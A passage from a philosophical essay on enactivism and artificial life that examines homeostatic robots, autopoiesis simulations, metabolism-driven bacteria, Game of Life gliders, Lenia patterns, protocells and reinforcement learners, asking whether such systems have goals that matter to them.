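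Like these volunteers, the robots adapt slowly, and only after their coordination has broken down. This similarity gives some support to Ashby's general idea, but it doesn't show that human brains rely on neurons of this kind. However, people readapt after they take the goggles off, in some respects almost at once, whereas Di Paolo's original robots did not recover a second time when their sensors went back to normal.

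### When internal stability and good behavior come apart

A robot can score well for reaching lights and for keeping its neurons' firing rates in range without either depending on the other. If someone swaps the sensors of such a robot, it drives away from the light while all its neurons stay in range, so nothing triggers a change and it never recovers. Di Paolo considers this the main fault of the design.

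A thermostat whose sensor sits too close to the radiator has the same fault, since the sensor reaches the set temperature while the room stays cold. An animal's internal stability is more closely tied to what it does, because its body chemistry will eventually be disrupted if it stops finding food.

Connections in such networks also tend to drift to their highest or lowest permitted strength and stay there. The network can then form few new arrangements, which may be why the original robots could not readapt. The permitted range of firing is arbitrary too, since firing outside it would not damage the robot.

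### A robot with a battery

Di Paolo's *Robotics Inspired in the Organism* describes another robot whose essential variable is the charge *E* in a battery that only light can fill:

rate of change of *E* = charge gained from light − *E*/2500

The robot has a simple controller in the style of Braitenberg's vehicles. The controller changes at random whenever the robot's charge is out of bounds, and otherwise stays the same. Di Paolo ran the robot through 20,000 lights and swapped its sensors halfway. The robot then drove away from the lights, its charge fell, and its controller kept changing at random until the robot could reach the lights again.

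The constant of 2500 determines how long the robot persists with a useless controller. If it starts with a charge of 10 and receives no light, its charge after *t* units of time is

*E* = 10 × exp(−*t*/2500)

The charge reaches a lower bound of 2 when exp(*t*/2500) equals 5, which takes 2500 × ln 5, or about 4,024 units of time. Each light lasts about 100 units, so the robot misses about 40 lights before anything in its controller changes. With a constant of 250, the controller would change after about four missed lights. The robot would waste less time on a bad controller, but a short run of bad luck could also make it abandon a good one.

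This robot cannot remain stable for long if it misses the lights, its only source of charge. The battery therefore solves the main problem of the earlier design, at least for a robot this simple. But a charge of 2 only marks where the random search begins. The robot would not cease to exist below it, and by the equation the charge never reaches zero. Di Paolo could instead have made the controller change whenever the charge was *above* 2. The search would then stop only when it found a controller that avoided light, and the robot would be just as ultrastable.

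### Making failure register inside the network

Hiroyuki Iizuka and Di Paolo later tried to get the same reliability from a neural network. They published the result in a conference volume edited by Asada, Hallam and colleagues (2008), *From Animals to Animats 10*. The new robot spent half of its trials during evolution in complete darkness, where it scored points for *failing* to keep its neurons in range. Iizuka and Di Paolo also changed the equation for each neuron:

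τᵢ × (rate of change of yᵢ) = −(yᵢ + 5) + Σ α sin(wⱼᵢ) zⱼ + Iᵢ

The added 5 gives a neuron a resting activity of −5. The firing rate now depends on activity alone, without a bias, so a neuron that receives no signals fires at 1/(1 + exp(5)), or about 0.007. A neuron's incoming connections change whenever its firing rate is below a threshold that evolution sets somewhere between 0 and 0.5. A rate of 0.007 is below almost any threshold in that range, so darkness tends to start a search for new connections. Without the added 5, the resting rate would be 1/(1 + exp(0)), or 0.5, and a neuron that receives no signals would count as stable in the dark.

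The sine keeps connections from getting stuck. As *w* grows, a connection's strength rises to a maximum of α, falls through zero to −α and rises again, so a steady change in *w* keeps producing new arrangements.

Iizuka and Di Paolo evolved ten robots with this design and ten with each of two simpler ones. They started each robot with random connections, so it first had to organize its own network. Robots with the new design that failed to reach the lights tended to lose internal stability too, whereas the neurons in the simpler designs mostly stayed in range whether or not the robot was reaching the lights. After a sensor swap, all ten of the new robots had a high chance of recovering, defined as reaching at least ten lights in a row before the 300th. In one run, Iizuka and Di Paolo swapped the sensors at the 13th light and restored them at the 30th, and the robot adapted both times.

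One of the simpler designs also included trials in the dark, but without the lower resting activity. It did poorly too, so rewarding the robots for instability in the dark was not enough by itself. The neurons also needed a physical tendency to become unstable when they received little input.

The new design makes recovery much more dependable, but Iizuka and Di Paolo themselves linked darkness to instability. If they had instead rewarded instability in the light and raised the resting activity accordingly, the robot would have had the same kind of reason to avoid lamps.

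### Catching circles and avoiding diamonds

The homeostatic robots recover a skill after a disruption. Randall Beer instead studied how a skill works, using agents whose connections never change. His agents move left and right along a floor to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds, the same task that Woolford and Egbert later gave their habit-forming robot. Sensors that each respond when an object crosses their line of sight feed a small evolved network.

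The agent Beer analyzed in most detail centers itself under the object, moves from side to side, and only gradually settles on catching or avoiding it, rather than identifying the object first and then moving. Its movements help produce the differences in sensor readings that it uses to tell the objects apart. In *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, Clark calls Beer's analysis a "tour de force" and points out that Beer chose a kind of behavior that seems on the surface to suit the traditional method of breaking a problem into parts.

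Dynamical analysis also showed that such agents respond to the absolute size of an object. In the original task, all circles had one width and all diamonds another, so an observer could not tell this from a response to shape. An observer who said that the agent "recognizes circles" would have been attributing the experimenter's categories to the agent. Di Paolo and Inman Harvey later evolved agents with objects of varying sizes, and these agents did distinguish the shapes.

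These agents show that a closed loop can do what people usually assign to a separate classification stage, but they don't show that catching a circle matters to the agent, because an agent that misses every circle is no worse off. Beer deliberately leaves metabolism out of the model and defends that choice.

### Autonomy as a function and as a form of organization

Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007), in *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, also used Beer's task to build an agent that appears to set its own goals. They evolved a version with an extra input. When the input is 0, the agent catches circles and avoids diamonds, and when it is 1, the agent does the opposite. The best agents succeeded more than 85 percent of the time.

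They then had two more neurons supply this input from inside the agent. On their own, the two neurons oscillate. When an object comes into view, they settle at a high or a low level, depending on where they are in their cycle. An observer might call the agent capricious, because it now catches a circle on one occasion and avoids it on the next. Its response depends on both its internal state and when the object appears.

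Di Paolo and Iizuka built this agent as an example of how *not* to model autonomy. They point out that the two neurons could be in another room and send their signal by remote control. A module that controls the rest of the system replaces a human operator without making the system any more autonomous. In their view, autonomy is a property of a system's organization, so no component can supply it by choosing goals.

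The comparison to a remote control is not enough by itself to make the argument, because with good enough radio links, someone could put any part of an agent in another room, including a person's brain. The better objection is that the two neurons' connections stay the same whatever the agent catches, so the part that chooses the goals does not depend on how well the agent achieves them.

Their alternative comes from Iizuka and Di Paolo (2007), in *Toward Spinozist Robotics*, which models a preference between two kinds of lamp, A and B. The title refers to the philosopher Baruch Spinoza, who held that each thing strives to persevere in its being. The robot has ten neurons. Each internal neuron has two stable ranges of firing, from 0.15 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 0.85, while the neurons that serve the sensors and motors have only one. The connection from neuron *i* to neuron *j* changes according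 to

change in wⱼᵢ = ηⱼᵢ zᵢ p(zⱼ)

The function *p* is zero inside the stable ranges and elsewhere pushes the firing rate towards the nearest one. If an internal neuron fires at 0.45, for example, *p* is negative, so the incoming connections weaken and the rate tends to fall towards 0.4. At 0.55, *p* is positive and the rate tends to rise towards 0.6. Evolution linked one set of stable ranges with approaching lamp A and the other with approaching lamp B.

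Iizuka and Di Paolo then presented both lamps together 100 times, in new positions each time. The robot always went to one of them. It tended to approach the same kind of lamp for many presentations in a row and changed its preference four times. When they stopped the connections from changing, at the 20th or the 50th presentation, the robot kept its preference for the rest of the test.

To test how firm a preference was, the experimenters restarted the robot from saved states with the lamps at different angles. From its state at the 20th presentation, it went to lamp B for nearly every arrangement. From its state at the 25th, shortly before its preference changed, it went to either lamp depending on the lamps' positions. In another test, the experimenters removed lamp A while the robot was on its way there, leaving lamp B in place. For most removal times, the robot did not approach B, although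 evolution had selected it to approach any lamp that appeared alone.

The surroundings also affect the preference. The robot changed preference an average of 1.16 times per 100 presentations under normal conditions, 0.25 times when the lamps always appeared at the same angles to its body, and 0.039 times when the lamps stayed in one place for an equally long time. The preference lasts because the robot's behavior keeps its neurons stable, and the stable neurons keep producing the same behavior. Iizuka and Di Paolo conclude that neither an internal module nor an outside event sets the preference by itself.

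The mechanism has also helped explain human behavior. Rachel Wood and Di Paolo used two stable ranges to model the A-not-B error, in which infants search for a toy in the wrong place. Their model reproduced the error and its disappearance with age, which supports the view that infants make the error because earlier movements persist.

The preference robot is a better model of autonomy than the capricious agent because its goal depends on its history of acting. But Iizuka and Di Paolo analyzed only one successful robot in depth. They describe its autonomy as "severely limited" because they imposed the stable ranges themselves, which means the robot moves between two goals that they provided.

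Their reading of Spinoza has a similar weakness. They define tension as a state that leads the system's organization to change, and satisfaction as a state in which the organization stays the same. By that definition, a robot whose connections can no longer change is permanently satisfied, even if it never reaches another lamp.

### Relearning with fixed connections

In *The Dynamics of Associative Learning in an Evolved Situated Agent*, Izquierdo and Harvey (2007) evolved agents that learn while their connection strengths stay fixed, which shows that adaptation does not always require a second mechanism that rewires the first. The agents search for food, which is associated with one of two temperatures. Evolution cannot build in the right choice, because it depends on the agent's experience, and an agent may have to learn a new association within its lifetime.

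A single neuron is enough to show how this is possible. Suppose it has a connection to itself with a fixed strength of 10 and a bias of −5, so that its activity changes according to

τ × (rate of change of *y*) = −*y* + 10 / (1 + exp(5 − *y*))

With no other input, the activity can rest at about 0.07 or at about 9.93. A brief signal that raises it above 5 sends it to the higher level, where it stays after the signal ends. The neuron now holds a record of the signal, although no connection has changed. If its activity influences the motors, the agent can seek warmth after one experience and cold after another. A network of several neurons can store much more. In *Associative learning on a continuum in evolved dynamical networks*, Izquierdo, Harvey and Beer extended the method from separate temperatures to a continuous range.

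These results limit what we can conclude from Ashby. To adapt, an agent has to change something in response to its experience, and the change has to last longer than a single reaction. But this lasting state can be the activity of the same neurons that control the agent's movements, so there may be no separate second loop.

Ashby's arrangement still has an advantage when something unforeseen happens. Izquierdo and Harvey's agents evolved in a world where the association between food and temperature varied, so evolution could prepare them for that problem. Some of Di Paolo's robots recovered after their sensors were swapped, even though they had never encountered this before. Instability in their neurons indicated a problem without identifying its cause.

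Evolving agents that learn can also require more help from the designer, as earlier work by Elio Tuci, Matt Quinn and Harvey shows. They wanted a robot with fixed connections to learn whether a light marked the place of a hidden goal or stood far from it, each of which was true half the time. When they rewarded only reaching the goal, the robots that evolved ignored the light, followed a fixed route and succeeded in half of the trials. They therefore gave extra points for approaching the light in early generations and withdrew them in later ones. Robots evolved that used the light to learn where the goal was only after the experimenters had made the light relevant in this way.

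### Why the designer still sets the bounds

The experiments show that an agent can recover from a disruption that neither its designer nor its evolution prepared it for, even if the rules by which it changes do not describe the task. Its internal stability has to depend on its behavior, so that failure disturbs that stability. Recovery takes time and is reliable only if the agent has enough different arrangements left to try.

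None of this required the agent to have a stake in the outcome. Researchers chose the permitted firing rates, the battery's lower bound and the preference robot's two stable ranges. With different choices, the same mechanisms would have made the agents pursue something else just as persistently.

If the bounds were flexible, someone would still have to write the rule for moving them. Physiologists use the term allostasis for regulation that anticipates a need and adjusts its own settings, as when blood pressure rises before exertion. *[Social] Allostasis* (2025) contrasts this with correcting errors around fixed set points. A battery robot with allostasis might raise its lower bound before a long night, but its rule for doing so would need a standard for telling a good move from a bad one. Di Paolo and Iizuka would prefer bounds that form through the agent's own history of interactions, but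 none of their agents has such bounds.

A cell's limit is the point at which it has too few nutrients to hold together, so nothing has to store that limit as a number. The simulated robots' bodies last no matter what the robots do, so they have no limit until a programmer writes one in. A model without the programmer's number would have to make the agent's continued existence depend on what the agent does.

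## Whether models can capture the agency of living things

Enactivists accept that a simulated robot with an indestructible body can teach us a good deal about how animals behave. They object that such a model assumes what they most want to explain. On their view, an organism is an agent because it keeps itself in existence, whereas the robot exists because a programmer wrote it into the simulation. The disagreement is about how much of a living thing a model can leave out and still model agency.

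### The case for leaving out metabolism

Randall Beer, whose simulated agents catch circles and avoid diamonds, has defended leaving metabolism out. As Froese and Ziemke report his argument, an animal's normal behavior involves only a small, orderly part of everything that could happen to its body, so a model of behavior can ignore most of the body's structure. Only living animals behave, so the model can also assume that its animal is alive. Death then appears as a boundary, a set of states after which no further behavior is possible. In the notation used earlier for the sensorimotor loop:

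a′ = A(a, s(e′)) while *a* is inside the boundary, and no next state once it is outside

A model of a lizard moving between sun and shade could represent body temperature as a single number and end the run when it passes, say, 45 degrees. The model would not need to include the proteins that heat destroys.

Barandiaran and Moreno argue that an animal's nervous system is partly decoupled from its metabolism. Neurons need a constant supply of oxygen and sugar, but as long as they get it, which neuron fires next depends mostly on other neurons and the senses. If so, a model that leaves out metabolism follows a division that exists in the animal.

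Experiments on bacteria give mixed evidence about how far behavior can be separated from metabolism. *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010) reviews them. In 1969 Julius Adler showed that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it cannot metabolize and ignores some that it can. Some mutants lost their attraction to a chemical they could still metabolize. Adler concluded that receptors on the cell's surface guide the swimming independently of metabolism. Later experiments, however, found some metabolism-dependent swimming in *E. coli* too. In *Azospirillum brasilense*, blocking the metabolism of an attractant abolishes the attraction to that chemical and no other. A model can therefore reasonably leave out metabolism for much of what *E. coli* does, but in *Azospirillum* this would omit the main cause of the behavior.

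Froese and Ziemke accept these abstractions as long as modelers remember making them, but they call the resulting models "essentially partial models of natural agency". A model of how an agent and its environment affect each other can explain how a behavior works, but not why anything in that exchange matters to the agent, because the modeler assumed the agent's existence and drew the boundary by hand. A real lizard's upper temperature limit follows from what heat does to its body. In the lizard model, someone could change that limit from 45 degrees to 5 and the program would run just as well, even though the simulated lizard would then die in mild weather.

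I think both sides are right, but about different questions. Beer's method is a sound way to find out how a lizard keeps cool, but it cannot explain why the lizard should keep cool. A model can answer the second question only if the boundary follows from the way the agent maintains itself, and several researchers have tried to build such models.

### A ring that repairs itself

Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe published the first computer model of autopoiesis, or self-production, in 1974. Three kinds of particle move about on a grid: many substrate particles, a catalyst, and links. They follow three main rules:

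catalyst + 2 substrate → catalyst + link

link + link → chain

link → 2 substrate

Substrate can pass through a chain of links, but the catalyst and loose links cannot. The catalyst produces links around itself, and these sometimes join into a closed ring that encloses it. When a link in the ring decays, a loose link from inside may drift into the gap and close it.

The ring maintains itself in the sense that the reaction inside it replaces its parts, and the ring keeps those replacements from drifting away. The programmers supplied the particles, the rules and the catalyst. The catalyst never decays, and nothing in the system produces it. As evidence, they printed snapshots of a ring forming and a ring repairing a break.

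The published rules were not enough to keep the ring repaired. In 1997 Barry McMullin and Varela reported that loose links inside the ring tended to bond to one another, which left none free for repairs. The original program had another rule, missing from the article, that stopped loose links from bonding near a chain. The repairs were real, but the ring lasted because of this unpublished rule. According to Beer's *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, most later work on such models also concentrated on showing that autopoiesis can occur, with little mathematical analysis.

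Takashi Ikegami and Keisuke Suzuki extended the model so that the cell could move. Links could enter the membrane, leave it at sharp corners, and shift into neighboring spaces. In a uniform environment the cell wandered at random. When one side had more substrate, the cell moved toward it, because its membrane broke and mended more often on the opposite side. Rounder cells moved faster than spiky ones. Nobody had programmed the cell to move toward substrate, so Froese and Ziemke call this a minimal model of intrinsic teleology.

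That seems generous, because the cell does not regulate its movement. It drifts towards substrate as a side effect of repairing itself. Froese and Ziemke suggest that the model could be improved by letting the cell control how fast it removes links. A higher removal rate makes the cell rounder and therefore faster, so the cell could use this control to adjust how it searched. They admit that it is unclear under what conditions such control would arise without a designer adding it.

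### A bacterium steered by its metabolism

Egbert and colleagues started from a different simplification. Their simulated bacterium has a ready-made body, and its metabolism is a single reaction in which a catalyst helps to make more of itself:

material + energy → catalyst + waste

The catalyst continually decays, so the cell has to keep making it. The more catalyst the cell contains, the more often it tumbles. A well-fed cell tumbles so often that it stays roughly where it is, while a hungry one swims off in a random direction. Unlike *E. coli*, the cell does not compare the present with the recent past, but wanders until its metabolism is doing well.

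A simplified equation shows where this metabolism's limit comes from. If *C* is the amount of catalyst, *M* and *E* are the amounts of material and energy in the cell, *k* is the speed of the reaction and *d* is the rate of decay, then

change in *C* = *C* × (*k* × *M* × *E* − *d*)

Suppose *k* is 0.4 and *d* is 0.1. When *M* and *E* are both 0.8, the bracket is 0.156 and the catalyst increases. When they are both 0.3, it is −0.064 and the catalyst decreases. The catalyst stays constant when both are 0.5, although nobody entered 0.5 as a limit. In Di Paolo's robot with a battery, by contrast, the programmer chose the level of charge that counted as too low and could have reversed the rule. If someone reversed the bacterium's rule for tumbling, it would leave its food and its catalyst would decay, so the change would be a mistake by a standard that the experimenter did not specify separately.

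Egbert and colleagues released 100 of these bacteria at a time into a square world and varied how chemicals were distributed in it. The cells gathered around food, but largely stopped when a second food was available everywhere, because they were already well fed. When the experimenters blocked the metabolism of one of two foods, the cells stopped gathering around that food and kept gathering around the other. They also moved away from a poison, although they had no receptor for it. In another experiment, a food attracted only cells that had already picked up a compound they needed to use it.

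The most interesting test combined two resources, each increasing in a different direction, with a patch of poison. After 50 runs, the cells had gathered where the overall mixture kept the metabolism going, rather than where one or both resources were most plentiful. The metabolism itself weighs these influences against each other, which a cell with separate receptors would need extra machinery to do. It could do the same with a chemical that neither the cell nor its ancestors had encountered.

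Much of this depended on the modelers. They chose the reaction energies by hand, partly so that the model would show the behavior they were interested in, and they supplied the membrane and the link between catalyst and tumbling. The model's self-maintenance is limited to the concentration of a chemical and does not extend to a body. Swimming uses up none of the cell's resources, and a cell that runs out of food does not die. Its catalyst dwindles towards zero without reaching it while the cell keeps swimming, and the cell can recover if it comes across food again.

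Egbert and colleagues also point out that the behavior does not strictly require a catalyst that makes more of itself, since an ordinary reaction with the same effect on tumbling would have produced much of it. The experiments therefore support the idea that metabolism can guide movement, but they do not show that self-production guides it. Self-production is relevant to the separate question of why a shortage of food counts as a failure.

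Relying on metabolism alone also has drawbacks. In a later model, described in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, Egbert (2013) found that cells that responded only to their metabolism sometimes failed to do what would have prolonged their survival. In other situations, cells that responded only to their surroundings failed. A simple switch was enough to combine the two strategies. This fits the evidence that *E. coli* uses both, and it suggests that the partial decoupling Barandiaran and Moreno describe could benefit an organism in practice.

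### The glider's whole life

Beer has spent two decades studying a much simpler case, beginning with *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (2004). The Game of Life has only two rules: a live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbors are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. The glider, a pattern of five live cells, loses two of them at every step and gains two new ones, so it keeps its organization while replacing its parts.

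The glider in Conway's Game of Life is easy to destroy. At one stage in its cycle, it has three live cells in a row along one side of a three-by-three block. If someone switches on the dead cell in the middle of that block, the pattern breaks up and the grid is empty four steps later. A lone live cell well behind the glider vanishes at the next step without affecting it.

The Game of Life is so simple that Beer can list a glider's possible encounters instead of sampling them. *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* sets out to describe every interaction that a glider can undergo without ceasing to be one. Beer (2019), in *Bittorio revisited*, does the same for whole histories in small grids. The glider's state limits what the environment can do to it next, and the environment limits what the glider can do. Beer uses these limits to derive every possible glider "life", which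 nobody could do for a bacterium.

In the Game of Life, the programmer supplies the two rules and the grid's starting pattern. Neither rule mentions gliders, and they appear without anyone drawing them. Beer's *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis* starts with random grids and explains how the number of gliders changes over time from the rates at which they form, persist and break up.

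The glider is therefore the clearest example of a limit that follows from a system's own organization. It is a poor example of an agent, because it does nothing to avoid threats and moves along its diagonal even when the way ahead is fatal. It would also travel forever in an empty grid without taking anything in, whereas Jonas thought that an organism's freedom always comes with need. Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, use the glider to separate three kinds of fragility that enactivists had grouped together as precariousness: systemic, processual and thermodynamic. The distinction is useful because a system can be fragile in one way and not in another, like the glider, which falls apart easily but never for lack of energy or matter.

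### Searching for agents in Lenia

Lenia is a continuous version of the Game of Life. Each cell holds an amount of "matter" between 0 and 1, and the same rule updates all of them:

a′ = a + Σ wᵢ gᵢ(nᵢ), cut off at 0 and 1

Here *n* is a weighted sum of the matter around the cell, *g* converts that sum into growth or shrinkage, and *w* sets how much each of several such terms counts. Bert Chan and others had found many gliding, creature-like patterns in Lenia, largely by hand, but most of them fell apart when they hit something.

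Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search*, automated the search for tougher patterns. Their version of Lenia has ten growth terms with 132 adjustable parameters, and they added obstacles that destroy any matter touching them. Their search program picks a position on the grid and finds the earlier attempt that came closest to it. It then adjusts that attempt's parameters and starting pattern to try to make the matter form a disk at the chosen position after 50 steps. As the search continues, the program picks positions further away and eventually among the obstacles.

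Hamon and colleagues then tested each result for much longer than the search had. They checked whether the pattern held together as a single lump and traveled some distance, and whether it survived at least 95 percent of 50 runs of 2,000 steps each in a field of 24 obstacles. Of the 1,600 results from ten searches, 486 held together and moved, and 261 of these also passed the obstacle test. Random guessing with the same number of simulations produced 30 moving patterns, 20 of which passed the obstacle test.

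When a pattern hits an obstacle, it loses part of its body, regrows it and moves off in a new direction. It has no sensors, so the obstacle changes its course by damaging it. Hamon and colleagues confirmed this by erasing part of a pattern in an empty grid, which also made it change direction. Many patterns coped with things the search had never included, such as walls, random noise and other patterns, but fast-moving obstacles often destroyed them.

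Hamon and colleagues call this a primitive form of sensorimotor agency, because the patterns form themselves, maintain themselves and find their way around obstacles. They are much better than the glider at maintaining themselves and getting around obstacles, and unlike a robot, they have no body apart from the activity that maintains it. But regrowing a shape is not yet adaptivity in the stricter sense, because no separate process detects that the pattern is close to falling apart. Hamon and colleagues suggest that the finished shape is a strong attractor, so the pattern returns to it much as a marble rolls back to the bottom of a bowl.

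Another of their experiments raises doubts about whose goals the patterns pursue. The researchers added a new kind of element to the grid and searched for a rule that would make a pattern follow it, which let them lead the pattern around by moving a disk of this material. The pattern gained nothing by following the disk, and the added rule sometimes destroyed it. Animals also follow harmful lures, but those lures usually exploit something the animal needs, and these patterns have no need that the disk could exploit.

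In the preprint, Hamon and colleagues (2024) called their test for a single lasting lump an "empirical agency filter". In the published version, they renamed the test a "stable soliton filter" (a soliton is a pattern that keeps its shape as it travels) and reserved the word "agent" for patterns that also move and survive the obstacles. The newer name is better because a motionless blob could pass the test.

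### Microbes, droplets and vesicles

EcoBot-II, a robot that Chris Melhuish and colleagues built in Bristol, gets its electricity from living microbes. Bacteria in its fuel cells release electrons as they digest raw organic matter, such as dead flies. The robot seems closer to an animal than one with an ordinary battery is, because the bacteria that power it can die.

Even if the robot could also find enough food for its microbes, Froese and Ziemke would not call this a metabolism, because the microbes produce themselves but not the robot. If the microbes died, the robot's wheels and circuits would remain, and someone could install a new colony. Melhuish and colleagues similarly describe the arrangement as a symbiosis between robot and microbes. A cow also depends on microbes to digest grass, but it uses what they release to build and repair its own body.

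Froese and Ziemke suggest that the self-maintaining unit might be the imagined robot's cycle of activity rather than the machine, since its foraging and its microbes depend on each other. The idea is attractive, but the same would be true of the robot vacuum cleaner and its charger.

In *Self-Concern Across Scales*, Sims (2022) thinks a machine could be concerned about its own continuation without being biological. Its processes would only need to do the same job as those in living things. But Sims counts taking in energy to defend one's boundaries and maintain one's organization through self-production among the necessary features. EcoBot-II takes in energy but uses none of it for these purposes.

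Chemists can make things that move without machinery. In 2007 Martin Hanczyc, Ikegami and colleagues put drops of oil containing a reactive fatty compound into alkaline water. At the surface of a drop, the compound reacted with the water to make a soap-like substance. This made the surface tension uneven, which created a flow that pushed the drop forward. The drop kept moving into fresh water, leaving spent water behind, and it could follow a gradient of alkalinity. To an observer it seems to search for something. The reaction uses up the drop's fuel without replacing it. When the fuel is gone, the drop stops moving but remains a drop of oil, so in Jonas's terms it does not have to keep going in order to exist.

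Other chemists have focused on self-production. In 2001 Pier Luigi Luisi's laboratory made vesicles, microscopic bubbles with walls of fatty acid, in which one reaction produced the wall material and another destroyed it. The vesicles grew, stayed roughly as they were or disappeared, depending on the relative rates of the two reactions. In 2025 Juan Pérez-Mercader's group at Harvard reported that simple non-biological molecules assembled under green light into vesicles that released material for a new generation.

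Vesicles like these are protocells, simplified stand-ins for a living cell. They come closer to self-production than EcoBot-II or the oil drops, but they do much less. The experimenters provide the ingredients and the light, and the vesicles cannot seek out more. Other laboratories enclose DNA in vesicles together with the machinery that reads it, and some of these vesicles have made lipids for their own membranes. Their ribosomes, which build proteins, usually come from *E. coli*, and the vesicles cannot replace them when they wear out.

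### Producing itself or depicting something that does

A vesicle that makes its own wall physically produces it, whereas a simulated bacterium "makes" catalyst only in the sense that a number in the computer's memory increases. Froese and Ziemke report that enactivists disagree about whether a computer model of a self-producing system could itself be self-producing. They treat such models as a kind of thought experiment whose consequences follow from its premises but are too hard to see without running the model.

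*Genealogies of organizational closure* (Rubin, Roli and colleagues, 2026) argues that no algorithm can fully capture self-production. It accepts that a computer can simulate many aspects of a living thing, but argues that an algorithm only determines the next state from the present one, whereas an organism also produces the conditions that make its own activity possible. A cell's enzymes, for example, drive reactions that produce more enzymes, but nothing that happens in a simulated cell builds or repairs the processor running the simulation.

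Rubin and colleagues connect their claim with Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains truths it cannot prove. They do not say the claim follows from Gödel's proof, and the point about the processor does not depend on that proof.

Someone could reply that a bacterium does not produce the laws of physics either. If the processor plays the part of physics in the simulated world, it is unfair to require the simulated cell to maintain the processor. This reply works best for the glider, because the cells of the Game of Life do not stand for anything, whereas the numbers in the simulated bacterium stand for molecules that are not there. A glider made by playing the game with counters on a board would be just as much a glider as one on a computer.

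The reply is wrong because the counters on the board do not produce one another. A person places and removes them according to the rules, and if the person stops, the glider stays where it is, undamaged. A processor does the same job faster. Unlike a law of nature, it is a physical machine that needs power and can break, and the glider's organization does nothing to keep it running. A simulated bacterium can stop existing because it finds no sugar or because someone unplugs the computer, but its behavior responds only to the lack of sugar.

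A simulation can therefore instantiate a self-maintaining pattern without physically maintaining itself. Whether agency requires physical self-maintenance or only the pattern depends on how we read premise 3 of the argument drawn from Jonas, that things can matter only to a system that keeps itself in existence. Jonas clearly meant physical existence. A functionalist may accept the pattern as enough, but then has to explain why anything is at stake for a glider made of counters, which could sit untouched on its board for a century. I find the physical reading more convincing. It does not exclude machines, since a robot or a vesicle could meet its requirement, and a program that worked to keep its own computer running would come closer to meeting it than any of these simulations.

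### Designing the conditions instead of the agent

The models also differ in how much of the agent was designed. Under Froese and Ziemke's principle of constitutive autonomy, the designer can set up only the conditions for an agent and cannot directly influence the agent itself. They call this the problem of engineering second-order emergence.

Hamon and colleagues present their search as a way of tackling this problem. It adjusts the laws of a small world in which the agents form. But it also adjusts the starting pattern and rewards matter for ending up as a compact disk in a chosen place, so the designers roughly described the individual they wanted. Without such guidance, 117,000 random attempts produced only 30 moving patterns.

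*Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (2025) describes a more general search, which uses AI models trained on images and text to look for simulations that match a described phenomenon or keep producing novelty. It works in the Game of Life, Lenia and several other simulated worlds, and it saves a great deal of trial and error. But the models recognize what looks alive to people, and a pattern can look alive without maintaining itself.

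The demand for no direct influence may be too strict. A brewer chooses the sugar, the temperature and the strain of yeast, but the need for sugar belongs to the yeast. Setting up an agent's conditions does not make its goals external if the agent has needs that arise from its own organization. The Lenia patterns lack such needs, which is a more serious problem than their designers' guidance of the search.

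Hamon and colleagues propose adding a need for food or energy. In ordinary Lenia, matter appears wherever the rule produces growth, so a damaged pattern can rebuild itself without taking matter from elsewhere. *Flow-Lenia* (Plantec, Hamon and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the total amount of matter stays the same and different kinds of pattern can compete for it. Conservation alone does not create a need, because a pattern that never loses matter has nothing to replace. The pattern would also have to leak or decay, as a cell does, and find new matter before it lost too much.

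## Learning agents, language models and robots judged by these standards

Almost nobody who builds AI systems today tries to make them maintain their own existence. Engineers train them to do tasks such as playing a game, writing software or tidying a kitchen. These systems are far more capable than any simulated bacterium, so we can use them to test whether capability alone brings a system closer to having goals of its own.

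### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from numerical rewards for its actions. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026) argues that this approach has more in common with enactivism than the rest of machine learning does, because the program gathers its own experience and its actions affect what it observes next. Although Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, the paper still finds a large gap between it and enactivism.

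Rafiee and Sutton ask whether a system can evaluate its own performance and, separately, whether the standard it uses is its own. An image classifier cannot evaluate its own performance, because people have to supply the correct labels. A thermostat can measure how far the room currently is from the set temperature. A reinforcement learner can evaluate a whole sequence of actions by its results, even if the benefit came much later. But all three get their standard from someone else, who writes the labels, sets the temperature or defines the reward.

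*Machine learning, functions and goals*, in which Patrick Butlin argues that reinforcement learners are agents, explains how a program can learn from delayed benefits. Its example is a program that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score. The program keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward that will follow if it takes action *a* in state *s*. After each action, it corrects the estimate by a fraction of

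error = *R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Here *R* is the reward it has just received, *s*′ is the new state, *a*′ is the best action available there, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a game gives 10 points for opening a door and nothing for picking up the key. All the estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and the program corrects each estimate by half the error. The first time it opens the door, the error is 10, so the estimate for opening the door rises to 5. The next time it picks up the key, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0, or 4.5, and the estimate for picking up the key rises to 2.25. The program now tends to pick up the key, even though doing so earns no points.

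By Butlin's standard, the program is a minimal agent because it picks up the key in order to open the door. He denies that a second program trained by supervised learning to copy its every move would be an agent, because that training would take no account of what the moves lead to. He accepts that the original is still an agent after engineers stop it from learning, because it learned its moves from their consequences. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, adds that programs that use a model of their environment to search ahead may even act for reasons.

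A learning history can settle which goal an agent has, a question the sensorimotor loop alone left open. The vehicle pressed against a lamp could have had the goal of reaching the light or, equally well, of running its motors fast. If it had learned its behavior from a reward for light, that history would favor the first. But such a history does not show that anything is at stake for the program. If a programmer changes the reward for opening a door from 10 points to −10, the program will learn to leave doors shut and will not be harmed by the change. While the program is still learning, a tendency that stops earning reward is replaced by another, much as an unpracticed habit is in Egbert and Barandiaran's simulation. Once engineers freeze the program, its tendencies no longer change, and it will keep playing the same way if someone disconnects the score.

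Butlin sets aside the enactive conditions for agency because they focus on biology. So he may be right about minimal agency without showing that a reinforcement learner has a world that matters to it.

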